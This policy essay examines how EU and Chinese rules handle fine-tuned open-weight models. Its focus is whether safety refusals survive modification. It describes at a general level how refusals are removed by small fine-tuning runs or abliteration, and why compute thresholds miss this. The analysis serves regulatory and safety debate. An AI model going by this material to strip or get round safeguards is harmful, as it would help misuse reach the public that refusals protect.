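By this standard, OpenAI supplied much of the evidence for the last claim in the table, for biology and cybersecurity in August 2025. Its own team reduced refusals to almost nothing, which counts against the claim that they are hard to remove, at least for a well-funded attacker. Someone who wants to fine-tune gpt-oss for a customer service chatbot needs evidence for the first claim, which a worst-case test doesn't provide.

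## Official rules for modified models, and whether safety belongs to the model

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for customer service will usually have no duty under the EU's AI Act to check whether the new version still refuses harmful requests. The Act puts its duties for AI models on the "provider", which is normally still whoever trained the original. In that sense, EU policy lets the original model's safety work count for modified versions, although the officials who wrote the rules show little sign of believing that safety training survives modification.

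### When a modifier becomes a provider

The rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A provider is a person or organisation that develops such a model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Uploading a model to a public hub can count as supplying it, in which case the uploader is the provider, not the hub.

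Taken literally, this could mean that every company that fine-tunes Llama and publishes the result under a new name is a provider. Under the Act, a fine-tuned model can count as a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when it does. The European Commission considers that someone who modifies a model becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

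A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed figure instead. For most models this is a third of $10^{23}$ operations. For models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models, it is a third of $10^{25}$, because the Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations belongs in that category.

Even modifiers who cross the threshold have limited duties. For most models, they must document the modification, have a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. If they release the result under a free and open-source licence, they can generally skip the documentation. None of these duties requires a safety test. Only those who cross the threshold with a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce the risks of the new version.

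The criterion was still in place in spring 2026, when the European Commission repeated it in an FAQ and warned that the approach may change. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, though providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has mostly relied on technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers where talks aren't enough.

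The texts differ on how firm the one-third threshold is. The guidelines call it indicative and require a case-by-case assessment, and the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge reads it as a general presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is stricter, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. Someone who uses little compute to remove the refusals from a very advanced model might become its provider under the looser reading, because the systemic risk has changed, but would not under the stricter one.

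### Half a millionth of the original training

The computing needed to train a language model is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to run the model and four more to work out how to correct it. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which gives $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Fine-tuning the same model on a million tokens takes about $4.2 \times 10^{17}$. The times below assume a single GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second.

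| | Operations | Share of original training | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ | 100% | 67 years |
| One-third criterion | $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 33% | 22 years |
| Fine-tuning on a million tokens | $4.2 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.00005% | 18 minutes |

The number of parameters is the same in both runs and cancels out, so the criterion is in effect whether the modifier trained on more than a third as much text as the original developer did. For this model, the threshold is about 667 billion tokens.

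Removing refusals takes less than a million tokens of training. A hundred examples were enough for the smaller versions of Llama 2-Chat, and ten passes over a hundred 500-token examples come to half a million tokens. Abliteration edits the weights without further training, so it adds almost nothing to measured training compute.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Even at a thousandth of the original compute, modifiers could train on 2 billion tokens without reaching it, two thousand times as many as in the example. A threshold low enough to cover the removal of refusals would also cover nearly every customer service chatbot. Regulators couldn't use compute to separate the two, because training on a million tokens of harmful answers takes exactly as much compute as training on a million tokens of medical notes. Compute measures the amount of training, but the loss of refusals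 depends heavily on the content of the data and how the training is run.

### Why the Commission uses compute anyway

A modifier can estimate compute before starting and without running any tests. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable one at present. It expects a modification above the threshold to change the model significantly. Such a modification would also use a lot of new data, which matters for the copyright duties. The threshold is relative because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so people who modify large models would reach a fixed threshold sooner.

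Rules for modified models can also burden small developers. A single small Llama model has hundreds of derivatives, many of them made by individuals who couldn't meet a large company's obligations. The European Commission presents the high threshold as a way to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. It concedes in its guidelines that few modifications may meet the threshold today, and describes the threshold as primarily forward-looking.

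The main alternative is to judge a modified model by its behaviour. Pacchiardi, Burden and Martínez-Plumed (2025) compare two ways regulators could decide whether an altered model counts as new under the Act. They could measure changes in its capabilities or in its answers to individual questions, or they could rely on proxies such as the compute and data used. Comparing answers would show whether the model refused less often, if the questions included harmful requests. Comparing capabilities probably wouldn't, because models with their refusals removed have kept nearly the same benchmark scores.

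But Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a behavioural threshold is hard to set, and they call for experiments on how well the proxies predict changes in behaviour. Repeated runs by Fraser and colleagues also showed that measurements of refusal are noisy, so chance alone could determine who falls on which side of a legal line.

These are good reasons not to make every modifier a provider, but weaker ones for asking nothing of modifiers below the threshold. A duty to state whether anyone has tested the new version's refusals would add very little work and could apply without a provider's other obligations.

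### Refusals in the most advanced models

The EU trusts safety training much less in systemic-risk models. A provider whose model passed the compute threshold may argue that it doesn't belong in that category, but the European Commission won't accept the argument that safety measures have removed the risk. Training a model to refuse therefore doesn't exempt its developer from the stricter rules.

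Providers can show that they meet those stricter rules by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Under its safety and security commitments, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. Providers must also consider how they release the model and how likely a safeguard is to become less effective.

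When companies assess systemic risk under the Code, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including ones with few or no safeguards, so testing only the polished chat model would not be enough. Companies must also give some outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

This standard is demanding for an open-weight model. No known safeguard withstands enough fine-tuning, so a developer can hardly base its case on the model's refusals. More plausibly, it would have to show that the risk is acceptable even without refusals, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss.

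Few companies have to meet this standard. The chairs who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warn that the $10^{25}$ threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and they want the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones. Training Llama 2 took about 8% of the computing needed to reach the threshold. Unless the Commission designates a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, the rules for models don't require its developer or anyone who modifies it to check whether its refusals survive fine-tuning.

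Rules for finished AI systems fill part of this gap. According to the European Commission, a chatbot's provider must tell people that they are talking to a machine, but this duty doesn't concern refusals. Systems for high-risk uses, including some in employment and law enforcement, need risk management and a conformity assessment. A substantial modification can require a new assessment, which is closer to a retest after fine-tuning. However, the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

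The EU's texts suggest that policymakers understood that an "aligned" model may not stay safe after modification. The Commission rejects safety measures as grounds for exempting a model, and the Code explicitly names fine-tuning attacks. The gap for smaller models looks like a decision about whom to burden, made with some awareness of what compute can't measure.

### When an earlier assessment can stand

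The European Commission also treats everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. Meta's pre-trained Llama 3.1 and its Instruct version would legally count as one model, although they are different checkpoints and refuse very different requests. The Commission says this definition gives providers certainty, because it is currently hard to say which changes are large enough to make a new model. In exchange, a provider of a systemic-risk model must keep assessing it throughout its life.

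Samwald and colleagues allow some shortcuts when a version is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Companies compare single versions, separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

A reference model must normally have passed the full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received the report. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also qualify, even though it may never have had such an assessment. In both cases, the company must know the reference model in detail and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

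The new version then has to meet three conditions: the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen; the version scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks; and no known difference, including in safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. If all three hold, the company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk or give outsiders free access to the version for testing after release. It still has to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

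Suppose a company has fully assessed an advanced chat model and then fine-tunes it on medical records. Both versions score the same on hacking tests, but the new one complies with 40% of harmful requests about hacking, up from 2%. The new version does not qualify for the cyberattack risk because the company knows that a safeguard has become weaker, though it would qualify on ability scores alone. It could also fail for biological weapons if the medical training raised its biology scores by more than a negligible amount.

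If the company never measured refusals, it might say that it knows of no difference. It would then have to argue that the loss wasn't foreseeable, which is difficult after several years of published experiments on benign fine-tuning. The condition would still be stronger if it specified a before-and-after refusal test.

A company could rarely use this shortcut for a derivative of someone else's model, because it would need all the information required for the full assessment, and downloadable weights are only part of that.

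### China's two procedures

Chinese rules apply mainly to services offered to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. An application that directly uses a filed model, through a programming interface or by other means, can instead register with a local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The administration reported in January 2025 that 302 services had been filed by the end of 2024 and that 105 applications had registered during that year.

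Registration lets an application rely on the underlying model's earlier filing. That is reasonable if the application doesn't change the weights, although a new system prompt can change how the model behaves. The wording about directly calling a filed model suggests a company that fine-tunes the weights would need its own filing instead of a registration. But local offices apply the rules, and their practice may vary.

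The technical requirements that China published for these assessments in 2024 include a refusal test. The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample from a bank of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Much of the forbidden material is political, so passing is weak evidence that a model will refuse to help with fraud or weapons. But a refusal test can detect changes that a compute threshold can't, at least in services that have to be assessed. It is less clear whether the rules apply to someone who only uploads a modified model for others to download.

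### Proposals for people who modify models

Some researchers want rules aimed more directly at modification. Henderson and colleagues presented the early fine-tuning results in a Stanford University policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). They note that closed models with fine-tuning services are vulnerable too, a point *The Open-Weight Paradox* later made. They recommend that policymakers focus less on whether a model is open and more on downstream use, information sharing and reducing risks.

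The brief is good evidence that researchers thought policymakers needed this information. It doesn't show that any policymaker had relied on the word "aligned".

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) examine the policy choices in more detail in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. They call anyone who modifies another organisation's model a downstream developer and the original maker an upstream developer. Downstream developers can raise the risk by making a model more capable or by weakening its safeguards, deliberately or not.

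| Option | Main advantage | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Put duties on downstream developers | Reaches the people who change the model | They are numerous and varied, small ones would bear a heavy burden, and many lack information about the original model |
| Put duties on upstream developers | Targets a few companies with more resources | They can't foresee every modification and might restrict useful ones, and the regulator may be unable to step in if their safeguards fail |
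| Add no new regulation, but issue guidance or clarify liability | Keeps regulation narrow | May not reduce the risk enough |

The duties for downstream developers could include testing a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. Williams and colleagues would limit these duties to some developers, ideally those likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Clarifying liability would mean explaining how existing law on compensation for harm applies to people who modify models. The Commission's guidelines don't cover liability, but Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* considers it together with the AI Act's duties.

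Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both upstream and downstream developers. They expect that rules for upstream developers will have to cover the risks of modification. They also recommend that governments monitor downstream developers and be ready to impose targeted duties where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

This order makes sense for models that customers fine-tune on the developer's own servers, but less so for open weights, which the developer can't control after release. Downstream developers will always be able to raise the risk of a sufficiently capable open-weight model, so the condition for targeted duties would be met from the day of release. Such duties would be much easier to enforce against a company selling a chatbot than against an anonymous person uploading an "uncensored" version.

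### Is safety a property of the model?

All these proposals assume that safety is a property of the model, which modifying it can weaken. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, challenge this assumption in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that whether an output is harmful depends largely on context that the model often doesn't have.

Their main example is phishing. A phishing email can look exactly like a normal message from a colleague about an urgent deadline, with a request to open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. A developer could reliably prevent this only by stopping the model from writing ordinary work emails. Email filters and web browsers are better placed to prevent it because they can inspect the attachment or the link. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences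 against misuse should be mainly outside the model.

This is a serious problem for refusal tests, because most of the tests behind the figures for Llama 2-Chat and its derivatives use requests that openly state a bad purpose. A well-trained model will refuse to write a scam email, but may write much the same text if the user leaves out the word "scam". For tasks like this, a low harmful-compliance rate overstates how much protection the model gives.

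O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in *AI Safety Is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). As the title indicates, O'Keefe agrees that context matters but rejects the general claim that safety is not a model property. One argument for this is that if two chatbots have the same users, filters and instructions, and only one of them explains how to make a nerve agent, the difference in risk comes from the models.

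Both positions fit the fine-tuning experiments. Changing only the weights removed Llama 2-Chat's refusals, but adding a safety prompt sharply reduced compliance with harmful requests in the version fine-tuned on maths. That version's refusal rate depended on both the weights and the prompt.

Where safeguards work best remains in dispute, and the answer differs by type of harm. Phishing supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because a phishing email has to pass through other systems before it does any damage. But when a chatbot encourages a distressed teenager to self-harm, the text itself does the damage. A company can put a filter around its chatbot, but someone who runs downloaded weights at home can leave the filter out.

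Rare, dangerous knowledge is probably the best case for O'Keefe's side, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked it whatever the user's purpose. Context still mattered, though, because someone could give the models the missing information.

### What a default refusal is worth

The other disagreement is about how much a refusal achieves if a determined person can get around it. In an earlier essay, *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that alignment is useful for people who mean no harm. The difficult cases involve people who mean harm but won't work very hard at it.

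Suppose 100 people ask a downloaded model for help with fraud. When it refuses, 80 give up and 20 find a version without refusals, so the default refusal has stopped 80% of the attempts. That is a large benefit if all 100 would have done equal damage, but the refusal has prevented almost no harm if only the 20 who persisted could have carried out the fraud.

There seem to be no good measurements of either share. The benefit also shrinks as modified versions become easier to find, and Hugging Face already hosts thousands of them. A default refusal therefore helps most against casual misuse by people who receive the model unmodified, and least against skilled attackers who choose their own checkpoint.

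Refusals can also be lost by accident, such as when a school fine-tunes a model for homework help. The students use whatever chatbot they are given, and most of them aren't attackers. Refusals have some value here under both Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and O'Keefe's. A rule requiring organisations to test the version they deploy, with its prompt and filters in place, would make sense on either view.
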